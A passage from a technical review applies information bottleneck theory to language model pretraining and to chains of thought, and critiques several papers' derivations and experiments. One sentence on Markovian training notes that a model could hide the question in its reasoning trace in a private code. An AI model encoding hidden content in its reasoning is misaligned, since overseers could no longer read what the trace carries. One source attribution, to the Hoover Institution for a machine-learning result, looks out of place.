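
The true bottleneck bound depends on how well the input predicts the target. Conklin and colleagues instead use the diagonal I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), which they acknowledge is generally a looser bound.

The researchers computed an optimal code for tokenisers with up to 50,000 tokens, using a 1999 iterative algorithm and word statistics from 300,000 C4 sentences. The algorithm began to fail with larger vocabularies. Where it worked, it reached the expected endpoint, at which the code holds all the information one token provides about the next. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, this endpoint was at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed that the bound is a straight line up to that point. They considered the flat part of the curve irrelevant because no open model had a single-token input information above 0.15.

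Reaching the right endpoint does not show the shape of the curve before it. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that the curve follows the diagonal when the target is a function of the input, but the current token rarely determines the next one. The 0.15 and the 0.7 also seem to be on different scales, because 0.15 is a share of the entropy over 100 reference points and 0.7 comes from token counts without reference points.

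A noisy version of the earlier four-value example shows how the ratio can mislead. Suppose X takes four equally likely values, and Y indicates whether X is in the lower or upper half but is wrong 11% of the time. X then carries 0.5 bits about Y. A code that records which half X is in needs 1 bit of input information and retains all 0.5 bits. No code can retain that much with less input information, so this one lies on the true optimal curve, yet its ratio is only 0.5.

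If the code itself also gives the wrong half 11% of the time, its input information falls to 0.5 bits and its target information to 0.29. This code is also on the true curve, and its ratio is higher, at 0.57, although it predicts Y less accurately. No code for this problem can have a ratio above about 0.61. So an optimal code can have a ratio well below 1, and the ratio can rise when a code discards useful information.

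A loose bound would not by itself undermine a result close to the diagonal. The true curve lies on or below the diagonal, so a model whose exact values were on the diagonal would also be on the true curve. However, the published values are estimates, and the diagonal is not a guaranteed bound when the labels leave out earlier text that the states reflect. Being on the diagonal also does not show that a model has learned anything, because a model that gave every text the same state would be there too, at (0, 0).

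Some four-token estimates cross the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from sparse samples and to all the models lying close to it. That is plausible, but information from outside the four-token window could also put a correct value above the diagonal. Either way, we cannot use these estimates to establish how close a model is to optimal.

### How rare labels push the ratio to 1

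Sparse samples cause a more basic problem than noise. Suppose every input sequence and every target sequence occurs exactly once. There are N positions, and the state at position i has soft weights qᵢ over the reference points. Each input group then contains a single state, so the average entropy within groups is

(1/N) Σᵢ H(qᵢ).

Each target group also contains a single state, and averaging over them gives the same sum. With q̄ for the average of all the weights, the estimates are therefore

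I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(q̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(qᵢ).

The ratio is exactly 1 as long as the states differ at all. It would be 1 for a trained model, a model with random weights, or random vectors unrelated to the text. Shuffling the labels among the positions would not change it, because both estimates would measure only how varied the states are.

Real samples mix repeated and unique sequences. Suppose, as an invented example, that positions with repeated labels contribute an average of 0.10 to input information and 0.06 to target information, a ratio of 0.60. Positions whose labels are unique on both sides contribute equally to both values, in this case 0.40.

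| Positions with unique labels | Input information | Target information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The model is the same in every row, yet it appears to approach optimal compression. Labels that occur two or three times cause a milder version of the same bias, because a small group of states looks less varied than the population it came from.

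This could explain why wider labels bring OLMo2 closer to the diagonal, since the share of unique labels must grow as the labels widen. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences and far more of three or four, while the sample has about 5 million positions. The sample is less sparse than these figures suggest, because language uses only a small fraction of the possible sequences and repeats some of them often.

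It could also explain why both values fall together late in training. The labels stay the same at every checkpoint, so their rarity alone cannot create a trend. But if the states become less varied during training, the contribution from unique labels falls equally in both values, and the model moves down the diagonal. The researchers' explanation, that preceding and following text have nearly the same distribution, predicts much the same path. Their published curves do not distinguish between the two explanations.

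The single-token results are more reliable because common tokens occur thousands of times in 5 million positions. In addition, a bias that moves both values together cannot make input information fall while target information holds steady. The correlation of 0.52 also comes from single-token labels.

### Sample-size and robustness checks

Conklin and colleagues were aware of the sparsity. They include four-token estimates only for reference, and they consider the estimates for one to three tokens reliable because these begin to converge by 5,000 passages. Their estimates apply to a particular sample, which they hold constant to compare models, and they say they are not trying to recover the true entropy of a model's states.

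Holding the sample constant makes comparisons fairer, but it does not remove a bias that pulls every model's ratio towards 1. An estimate can also look stable as the sample grows while it is still far from its final value, because doubling a sample of text adds many new three-token sequences and the share of unique labels therefore falls slowly.

Sampling bias can be large even in simpler language statistics. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) repeats a study of how the grammatical gender of nouns relates to the adjectives people use with them. Replacing the standard estimate from observed frequencies with a better one nearly halved the measured effect in each of the seven languages, although the effect remained significant in five.

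The other checks concern the two-phase pattern, and it passed them:

- The 7B model followed a similar path on text from Tulu and from MMLU, a set of exam questions, though both information values were higher than on C4.
- The pattern remained with 50 reference points instead of 100.
- All three OLMo2 sizes kept their two phases when the researchers gave every label equal weight instead of weighting it by frequency.

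The first two checks used single-token labels, so they support the result that was already the best supported. Equal weighting shows that a few very common tokens do not cause the pattern, but it also gives rare labels more influence, when a test for sparsity should give them less.

Two checks would settle much of the question about longer labels. The analyst could keep only positions whose input and target sequences both occur at least, say, 20 times, and see whether the ratio still rises with width. The analyst could also shuffle the labels, repeat the estimates, and subtract the results from the originals. If the shuffled labels also give a ratio near 1 and values almost as large as those from the real labels, the closeness to the diagonal comes from the sample.

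### Other studies of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest thing to an independent check in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They studied OLMo2 and Pythia checkpoints with a geometric measure that needs no input or target labels. They took the last layer's state at the final token of each of 15,000 web passages and calculated the matrix-based entropy of the variation between passages. The effective rank is the exponential of that entropy in nats. It is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and about 1.2 when the shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

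Li and colleagues found that effective rank changed in three phases. It collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, at a stage when OLMo2 7B produced repetitive text unrelated to its prompt. It then grew two- to threefold, and later it fell. OLMo2 7B may go through further rounds of expansion and compression later in training. The intermediate layers followed the same pattern as the last layer, and the pattern held for different samples, passage lengths and datasets.

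Both studies find expansion followed by compression in OLMo2 7B, but they disagree about OLMo2 1B and Pythia 6.9B. Li and colleagues report a compression phase in both, and in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters. Conklin and colleagues found that OLMo2 1B drifted off the diagonal and Pythia 6.9B kept expanding.

The choice of layer is probably not the reason, since effective rank behaved similarly throughout the network. Effective rank and soft entropy measure different things. Effective rank can fall because a few directions grow, even if every token remains as easy to distinguish as before. It also depends on the lengths of the states, which soft entropy ignores. So a model below 7B parameters can have a compression phase as measured by effective rank, and the claim that small models fail to compress holds only for soft entropy.

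An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why effective rank can fall without forgetting. They kept only the ten directions with the most variance and tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers. Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing would give. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 84.9%. The results were similar for OLMo2 7B, whose accuracy was 97.0% originally, 15.5% with only the top ten directions and 96.6% without them. The information the models needed was spread over directions with little variance, which barely affect the effective rank.

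They also related the phases to what the models learned. To measure memorisation, they compared each Pythia model's probabilities for answers to trivia questions with those from a lookup model, which finds the longest match for the preceding text in the training data. In 89% of cases the match was at most five tokens long. Agreement with the lookup model rose during expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the trivia questions rose mostly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases.

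Li and colleagues interpret this as a move from memorising short phrases to using longer context. That may be right, but trivia questions also test knowledge of facts, which a model could learn later than common phrases. Within each model's training run, effective rank correlated with SciQ accuracy at between −0.62 and −0.89. This is weak evidence that one affects the other, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The researchers also call their findings primarily correlational.

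Their small mathematical model suggests how compression could happen without any pressure to discard irrelevant input. The model is a linear network trained to classify examples with the same cross-entropy loss as language models. Each direction grows in proportion to its current size. The network first learns to separate the common classes, and its effective rank rises. When it reaches the rare classes, it has no unused directions left, so it puts the new information mostly into the directions that are already largest. Effective rank then falls while the network is learning to distinguish more classes.

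The toy network went through a compression phase only when some classes were more common than others, it had too few dimensions for its classes, and it was trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error. Language models meet all three conditions, because token frequencies are very uneven, the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, and pretraining uses cross-entropy. But the toy network is linear and its examples do not interact, so it shows only that these conditions can produce compression, not that they do so in a transformer.

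Other studies report similar changes but differ on the number of phases. In *The Shape of Learning* (2023), the intrinsic dimension of the states rose sharply early in training and then declined. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialised model trained on time series instead of text also went through a collapse and then an expansion, so those early phases are not specific to language. A model that had already learned from text seemed to skip the collapse.

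*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (2025) reports that compression occurs in repeated cycles rather than one long phase. The study compares the weight changes that would lower the prediction loss with those that would lower matrix-based entropy. During pretraining, the two alternated between pointing in similar and opposite directions, so learning to predict alternately reduced and increased the entropy. A curve based on widely spaced checkpoints could miss such cycles and show only the slower trend.

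### After pretraining

Conklin and colleagues found that post-training changed input information very little, so it does not simply continue the compression. Preference information was consistently higher in post-trained Llama and Gemma 3 models than in their pretrained versions, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers and again while it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. After 2,400 steps of this last stage, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than its starting version when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. The lower effective rank accompanied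 more reliable answers but a narrower range of solutions.

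## Treating a chain of thought as a bottleneck

Reinforcement learning has taught language models to write long reasoning traces before they answer, and some researchers now apply the bottleneck to that text instead of to hidden states. The question is the input X, the trace is the representation Z, and the correct answer is the target Y. One example in *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) is to find A + B when the cube of the two-digit number AB is 912,673. Z might include attempts with 98 and then 97, and Y is 16.

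A trace generated from the question cannot contain any exact information about the answer that the question lacks. Some methods built on the bottleneck still improve accuracy or shorten traces, but their derivations do not explain why.

### What the objective rewards

With these variables, minimising the 1999 objective, I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), favours traces that predict the answer and otherwise depend little on the question.

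The exact information that a chain of thought Z carries about the question X can change, unlike the exact input information in most hidden states. The model samples its chain of thought, so one question can lead to many different texts, and two questions can lead to the same text. Since I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), this information falls if the texts for different questions become more alike, or if the texts for a single question become more varied while the overall distribution of texts stays the same.

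The length of a chain of thought doesn't determine how much information it carries about the input. A 2,000-token preamble that a model repeats word for word before every answer carries none, while the single token "16" carries some. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak nevertheless define conciseness as a reduction in the explanation's length.

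Taken literally, the objective is best met by a trace with no reasoning. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions with ten equally common answers. A trace that contains only the answer carries 3.3 bits of information about the question and 3.3 bits about the answer. A trace with enough working to identify the question carries 10 bits about the question and the same 3.3 bits about the answer. At β = 2, the bare answer scores −3.3 and the full working scores +3.3, where lower is better. Massoli and colleagues describe the ideal trace as the minimal sufficient statistic of the question for predicting the answer, but when every question has one correct answer, that statistic is the answer itself. The 1999 problem ignores how hard a code is to compute, and that difficulty is the reason for writing out the steps.

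### Why a trace adds no exact information

The model generates Z from X and random sampling, without access to the correct answer. Once X is known, Y therefore has no further influence on Z, and p(z|x,y) = p(z|x). It follows that

I(Z;Y|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y) = 0,

and by the chain rule

I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(X;Y).

The question and trace together contain exactly as much information about the answer as the question alone. The trace by itself contains at most that much, by the data processing inequality. The model's weights are constants in this calculation, so the knowledge stored in them doesn't change either result.

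In the cube problem, 912,673 already determines the answer, so H(Y|X) is zero before the model writes anything. At that point, the model may still give the correct answer, 16, a probability of only 1/8, which rises to nearly 1 after it works out that 97³ = 912,673. Its uncertainty has fallen by about 3 bits because the answer has become easier to compute. Usable information includes this gain, but exact mutual information does not.

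Results from complexity theory support the same point. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) collects the few known lower bounds on the number of reasoning steps. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, a transformer still cannot solve problems outside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. If a conjecture about how efficiently computers can parse is true, even a number of steps proportional to the input's length is not enough to recognise every context-free language, a class that includes languages with nested brackets. In all these problems the input fully determines the answer, so the extra steps supply computation rather than missing facts.

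In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann et al. (2026) found experimentally that as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace could let a weaker model solve problems it previously could not. If the stronger model worked only from the question, its trace also added no exact information beyond what the question contained.

The result changes if something other than the question influences the trace. A web search can add information about the answer, and so can a person who knows the answer when writing the explanation. A calculator cannot, because its output is a function of what the model enters.

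The result also changes if Y is the model's own answer, which does depend on the trace. Liang's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Math* uses the chain X → Z → Y, in which the answer depends on the question only through the trace, so I(Z;Y) is at least I(X;Y). Fano's inequality, which converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate, then gives a lower minimum for predicting Y from the trace than from the question. This argument can apply to a model that answers by reading only its trace. For the correct answer, it has the same problem as Kowsher and colleagues' theorem. The chain holds only if Z keeps all the information X has about Y, and then the minimum error rate is the same for the trace and the question.

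Liang also reports strong synergy, which is information about the answer that only the question and trace together provide. When Y is the correct answer and the trace is generated from the question, I(Z;Y|X) is exactly zero, so synergy, which is one of its two non-negative parts, is also zero. A positive estimate must come from a limited predictor, a different choice of Y, explanations whose writer knew the answer, or estimation error.

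*CoT Information* studies a case where traces do carry new exact information. The learner does not yet know the function that maps questions to answers, and example traces help it rule out wrong candidate functions. The data processing argument about a single answer does not apply because the unknown is the function.

### Forcing the answer through the trace

An ordinary model can still read the question while it writes the answer. The chain of thought is therefore only one of two paths from the question to the answer, and a model could ignore it entirely.

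In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer from a trace of limited length without seeing the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the trace. The model could in principle hide the question there in a private code, but training discourages this by penalizing departures from the pretrained model's usual text. According to the Hoover Institution, the method recovers much of the performance of stronger baselines. Its traces also transfer better to other models, and the answers depend more on what the traces contain.

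This makes the trace a bottleneck, though not necessarily a narrow one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token trace can hold up to about 1,660 bits, which is enough to copy a short question in full.

In *Think Through a Bottleneck*, Zhu (2026) separates stages of reasoning without changing the model's weights. The task is to infer a rule from examples. One call to the model describes how to parse the examples, another derives a rule, a third turns the rule into code, and a fourth revises the rule if the code fails. The calls share no conversation history, and most of their intermediate reasoning is thrown away.

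On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 51.9% to 60.6% on a single run and from 62.8% to 76.8% with five runs, compared with a baseline that revised its code directly. A version that wrote out the same descriptions and rules without isolating the stages did substantially worse than the full method, so the isolation mattered. The gains support keeping old drafts and error messages out of the context, as the method does. However, every stage received the original examples again, so the rule is not the only path from the examples to the code.

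### A bottleneck term for reinforcement learning

In *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025) start from the standard objective and derive a term to add to reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model samples traces, a program checks the final answers, and the update favours tokens with a high advantage, meaning they led to better results than expected.

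Their main assumption is that training does not change the overall distribution of traces, averaged over questions. H(Z) is then constant, and minimising I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) is the same as minimising

β H(Z|Y) − H(Z|X).

They replace H(Z|Y) with an upper bound, H(Z|X,Y) + H(X|Y). The last term depends only on the data, which leaves

β H(Z|X,Y) − H(Z|X).

Estimating H(Z|X,Y) would require generating extra traces conditioned on the correct answer. To avoid this, Lei and colleagues set β = 2 and note that each token's contribution must lie between −Hₜ and Hₜ, where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token t. They write this contribution as λₜHₜ and replace λₜ with −Aₜ, where Aₜ is the token's advantage. Training therefore maximises the sum of AₜHₜ, which encourages varied choices at tokens with a high advantage and discourages them elsewhere.

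The derivation fails at this last step. The model writes its trace without seeing the correct answer, so H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|X), which Lei and colleagues also use to prove their generalisation bound. The objective then reduces to (β − 1) H(Z|X). At β = 2, λₜ is 1 for every token, so the theory implies that entropy should be lowered throughout the trace. The advantage does not estimate this constant. It can also fall outside the permitted range. For example, if only one of 16 sampled answers is correct, the usual normalisation gives its trace an advantage of about 3.9.

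The assumption that the overall distribution of traces stays fixed does not match their experiments either, because average response length grew during training.

Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on 17,000 mathematics questions. They used PPO, which estimates a separate advantage for each token, and DAPO, which gives every token in a trace the same advantage. The scores are percentages averaged over three sets of competition problems, with the best checkpoint chosen for each set.

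| Algorithm | No entropy term | Plain entropy bonus | Advantage-weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.5 | 29.5 | 33.7 |
| DAPO | 40.6 | 38.1 | 42.7 |

The plain bonus, which raises entropy at every token, lowered both averages, so raising entropy everywhere does not explain the gain. But the paper tested each term at only one strength, 0.001 for the plain bonus and 0.005 for its own term. With DAPO, nearly all of the improvement came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, where the score rose from 18.6 to 25.4. The score on the easiest set fell slightly.

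Lei and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation for the improvement. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy on correct traces and increase it on incorrect ones. Under DAPO, their term counteracts both changes. Their results are evidence for this way of controlling entropy, but they would be the same without the bottleneck interpretation.

### The conditional bottleneck

Massoli and colleagues want to shorten traces without losing accuracy. Because the model can read the question as it answers, they reward only what the trace adds to the question, and maximise

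I(Z;Y|X) − β I(X;Z).

With the correct answer as Y, the first term is always zero. The best trace is then one that carries no information about the question, such as an empty one. For the gain to be positive, Y has to follow a different joint distribution, which their appendix supplies:

P(x,z,y) = P(x) π(z|x) π(y|x,z).

The data provide the question X, and the model π generates the trace Z and then the answer. Y is now the model's own answer, and I(Z;Y|X) measures how much information the trace gives about that answer beyond what the question already gives.

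This gain does not measure how good the reasoning is. Suppose half of a model's traces for the cube problem lead it to answer 16 and the other half to answer 15. The trace then provides 1 bit about the model's answer. If training makes the model answer 16 every time, the gain falls to 0 bits. Massoli and colleagues require the model's answers to match the true distribution, which rules out the unreliable model, and they assume that each question has a single correct answer. Under those two conditions H(Y|X) is zero, so the gain is again zero.

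In practice they replace this term with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is sensible but does not depend on the conditional bottleneck. Usable information would be a better justification, since a particular model may predict the answer much better with the trace than without it.

The other part of the reward penalizes the trace's total surprisal, −Σₜ log Q(zₜ|z₍<ₜ₎), where Q is a frozen language model that sees the earlier tokens of the trace but not the question. The penalty is this total multiplied by a weight β. For example, if a trace of 5,000 tokens has an average surprisal of 0.4 nats per token, β = 0.00005 deducts 0.1 from the reward.

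The average cost is an upper bound on input information, but it also includes two other quantities:

average cost = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X) + D( P(Z) ‖ Q ).

H(Z|X) includes random variation in wording, and the divergence D includes any difference between the model's style and Q's. If a model starts each trace with one of eight phrases chosen uniformly at random, the expected code length under Q rises by at least 3 bits, although the trace's information about the input stays the same. A model can also reduce the code length just by writing more like Q.

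If Q gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the method penalises all tokens equally and becomes an ordinary length penalty. Massoli and colleagues present this as a strength of their framework, since it covers existing methods as special cases. This also means that a reduction in length alone is not evidence that their version is better than a plain penalty.

### Comparison with a plain length penalty

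To compare the two methods at similar trace lengths, they trained two small reasoning models with the uniform penalty at several strengths, tuned the other settings for each, and selected the version whose average length was closest to that of the surprisal-trained model. The table gives average accuracy and trace length over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The averages for the original models were calculated from their scores on the separate benchmarks.

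| Model | Original | Uniform penalty | Surprisal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 48.1%, 6,959 tokens | 46.0%, 5,224 tokens | 49.9%, 5,113 tokens |
| DLER-1.5B | 47.7%, 2,937 tokens | 47.0%, 2,813 tokens | 48.6%, 2,789 tokens |

A uniform penalty can also shorten the traces, but in this comparison it did not produce the gain in accuracy. The result is stronger for DeepScaleR than for DLER. DLER's traces became only 5% shorter, and with the mildest uniform penalty it reached 48.1% accuracy, half a point less than with the surprisal penalty.

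The lengths match only on average. DeepScaleR with the surprisal penalty used 13% more tokens on AIME 2024 than with the uniform penalty, and 24% fewer on GPQA. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using more tokens on harder problems. On GPQA, one version with a uniform penalty scored 31.8%, below the original model's 36.5%, even though it used slightly more tokens. Shorter traces cannot explain that drop, so something else about the training runs must have differed.

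Comparisons with published length penalties are less informative because the trace lengths differ more. One penalty reduced DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.2% to 24.4%, but it also cut the traces from 9,331 to 2,637 tokens, making them far shorter than those of any surprisal-trained version. The comparison is fairer for DLER-7B. On five mathematics benchmarks, the stronger surprisal penalty gave 52.9% accuracy with 1,640 tokens, while a length penalty gave 51.6% with 1,847.

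Massoli and colleagues argue that the surprisal penalty removes redundant reasoning. In the cube problem, the original model tried 98, found 97 and checked it again, using 965 tokens. The trained model reached 97 directly in 210 tokens. Across 1,432 pairs of traces from DeepScaleR, phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" fell from 12.2 to 7.5 per thousand tokens. But the comparison traces came from the most accurate model trained with a uniform penalty, whose traces were hardly shorter than the original model's. A uniform penalty that shortened the traces as much as the surprisal penalty did might have removed many of the same phrases.

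The form of the penalty does not obviously target filler, either. Fifty predictable tokens at 0.1 nats each receive the same total penalty as one surprising token at 5 nats, whereas a length penalty would penalize the fifty tokens 50 times as much as the one. Massoli and colleagues acknowledge that surprising tokens may be essential steps and rely on the accuracy reward to preserve those tokens.

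The gain at matched length is good evidence that a trace's penalty should depend on its content, but it does not show that the improvement comes from reducing I(X;Z). Letting Q see the question would test this directly. The penalty would then no longer bound I(X;Z), but it would still discourage unusual text. If accuracy and length stayed the same, the benefit would have to come from something else, probably from keeping the model close to Q's style.

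### Information gain at each step

Ton et al. (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs Through Information Theory*, use information to evaluate reasoning traces rather than to train models. They measure the information gain at each reasoning step, aiming to locate a model's errors without human labels for every step.

By the same argument as before, the exact gain from each step is zero if the question is included and the model wrote the step without other help. A positive gain has to be relative to some predictor. If p is the probability a predictor gives to the correct answer, the gain from step j for a single problem is

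log₂ p(y | x, z₁, …, zⱼ) − log₂ p(y | x, z₁, …, zⱼ₋₁).

The following probabilities for the cube problem are invented.

| Step | Probability of 16 after the step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Question only) | 1/16 | |
| The cube root is a little below 100 | 1/8 | 1 bit |
| 98³ = 941,192, which is too large | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| 97³ = 912,673 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| 9 + 7 = 16 | 1 | 1 bit |

The gains add up to 4 bits, the total improvement in the prediction. The attempt with 98 adds nothing for this predictor, although it is correct and rules out a candidate. A predictor better at arithmetic might give 16 a probability close to 1 from the question alone, and every step would then have almost no gain. A low gain can therefore mean that a step is wrong, that it is redundant, that the predictor could have done it unaided, or that it helps only later.

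Ton et al. tested their method on toy arithmetic, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and PRM800K (which includes human judgements of individual steps). They report that it identified failures much more accurately than methods based on final outcomes. This supports using information gain as a diagnostic tool. The result does not require traces to compress anything, because the method measures only information that helps predict the answer and has no term for information about the input.

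### The best length for a trace

If reasoning helps but unnecessary detail does harm, there may be an ideal amount of it. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, derive such an optimum from a bound on expected error. They treat each reasoning step as a move through a continuous space towards the solution, with some random noise of size σ. For a trace of L steps, and with constants grouped together, their bound has the form

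error ≤ R* + aLσ² + b √( L log(1 + c/σ²) ).

R* is the training error of the path without noise. The next term is the error from random drift. The last term grows as the path depends more on the particular question. It comes from a bound on mutual information, which links it to the bottleneck.

Gan and colleagues also argue that σ is proportional to 1/L. The drift term then shrinks as 1/L while the last term grows roughly as √(L log L), so the bound is lowest at some intermediate length. If we ignore the logarithm and write the two terms as A/L + B√L, their sum is lowest at L = (2A/B)^(2/3). If a harder task makes A eight times as large, the best length becomes four times as large.

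The bound's predictions about length depend mostly on how the noise σ changes with trace length L. If σ stayed the same for longer traces, both terms would grow with L, and any advantage of longer reasoning would have to come from R*. The length that minimizes the upper bound also may not minimize the actual error. Gan and colleagues say that their definitions of reasoning states and distances are theoretical tools, not computable functions, so nobody can insert measured values and predict a length.

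They therefore tested the trends. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B settled on longer traces for harder mathematics problems. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, larger models settled on shorter traces, and five training algorithms led to similar lengths. These results agree with the theory, but a much simpler explanation also predicts the first two trends, namely that harder problems need more steps and larger models can do more in each step. The experiments also measure the length that training settles on, which may not be the length that gives the highest accuracy.

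Correlations between trace length and accuracy do not show which length is best. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a 2026 finding that longer traces go with lower accuracy in mathematics and science, but harder questions can cause both. To find the best length, a researcher would have to vary the length while keeping the questions and the model the same.

### The limit on what tokens can carry

Some papers use "bottleneck" for a different problem, in which the trace carries too little information from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of size V can carry at most log₂ V bits, or about 17 bits if V is 100,000, and N tokens can carry at most N log₂ V bits. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times that of a single token.

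A bottleneck in this sense is an obstacle, and these researchers want to let more information through it, whereas the 1999 objective is designed to reduce the information in Z. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes written reasoning as lossy compression and compares it with latent reasoning, in which the model passes continuous vectors from step to step instead of words.

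The token bottleneck is less restrictive than the comparison of capacities suggests, because attention also lets later positions read hidden states from earlier ones. Only information going from the last layer back to the first has to pass through a token. A result completed in the final layers can reach the early layers in the next step only if it fits into the next token.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-layer transformer reasoning with vectors can solve graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a directed path connects two points. It can do so in D continuous steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on any shortest path. If each point has two outgoing links, there may be eight candidate points after three moves. One vector can represent all eight at once, while a written token would typically name only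 one.

Latent reasoning has more capacity than written reasoning, but it is worse at some problems. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that latent reasoning allows efficient parallel computation, but that written reasoning can solve some approximate counting and sampling problems that deterministic latent reasoning cannot. Written reasoning has this advantage because the model chooses tokens at random. Latent reasoning can also be harder to train. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* finds that rewarding only the final answer gives a weak learning signal and lets the intermediate vectors drift away from meaningful steps.

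*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) connects the two senses of "bottleneck". It studies Coconut, a training method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors. At each stage, the model must encode the steps so far in a single vector that helps it predict the remaining steps. The paper claims that this is mathematically equivalent to a conditional information bottleneck.

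Coconut's training objective rewards vectors that predict the later steps. But a bottleneck also needs a limit or penalty on the information the vectors keep about the earlier steps. A vector's size does not provide one, since even a narrow layer can preserve its whole input. The claimed equivalence therefore depends on an additional constraint, such as noise or limited precision, that makes some information about the earlier steps unrecoverable.

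## Information peaks at words such as "Wait"

In 2025, Qian and colleagues reported that a reasoning model's hidden states suddenly become more informative about the correct answer at a few points in its trace, often at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". They offer an estimate, two theorems, a comparison between models, an intervention and two applications as evidence. Such words do seem to mark places that matter in a trace, but the paper does not establish that the states there contain more information about the answer.

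### How the peaks were found

Qian and colleagues took 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset and recorded each model's last-layer state before every token it generated. They compared each of these states with the same model's last-layer state for the correct answer. In the conference version, they specify that this "answer" includes the worked solution as well as the final result. For the comparison they used HSIC, a kernel-based dependence score that is not in bits and can change with vector length.

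A step counts as a peak if its score is above

Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in that trace. To find the word at a peak, they applied the model's output layer to the state and took the most probable next token. A peak at "Wait" therefore belongs to the state from which the model is about to write "Wait". That state has not yet read the word.

The table gives averages per trace. Peak height is how far the peaks rise above the trace's median, in units of Q₃ − Q₁. The comparison models are the versions without reasoning training. No such version of QwQ-32B is public.

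| Reasoning model | Peaks | Share of steps | Peak height | Peak height, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 0.5% | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.5 | 4.8% | 4.52 | 3.36 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.3 | 3.6% | 3.08 | 2.65 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.8 | 2.1% | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 1.1% | | |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.6 | 3.2% | 3.29 | 2.43 |

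The traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests a limit of 512. Reasoning models often write far more than that on competition problems, so many of these traces may have stopped well before the answer.

### What the score compares

HSIC needs a sample of paired examples, but neither version of the paper specifies the pairs. They cannot be the 100 problems, because that would give one curve for the whole dataset, and the paper plots one for each problem. They also cannot be several steps of one trace paired with a single answer state, because the answer's kernel matrix would then be constant and centring would reduce the score to zero.

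A third possibility is that each coordinate counts as an example, so two states with 4,096 coordinates give 4,096 pairs of numbers. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, used Qian and colleagues' HSIC implementation with "a 512-dimensional subsample" of the state, which fits this reading. But for their Llama model they set the kernel width from distances between whole state vectors, which would make more sense if the examples were vectors, so the published descriptions leave the question open.

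It matters a great deal. If the coordinates are the examples and the kernel is wide, the score is approximately

Cov(hₜ, h_y)² / σ⁴,

where hₜ is the state at step t, h_y is the answer's state, and the covariance runs over coordinates. This measures how much two vectors resemble each other. Mutual information instead concerns how the state varies with the answer across many problems. A state that was identical for every problem would carry no information about the answer, yet it could resemble every answer's state and get a high score each time.

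Sentence boundaries could produce such a resemblance. "So", "Let", "Okay" and "Wait" usually begin sentences, so the states that predict them usually follow a full stop or a line break. A worked solution also tends to end with a full stop. If Qian and colleagues used the state at its last token (they do not give the position), both states would come from the end of a sentence and could be similar whatever the answer was.

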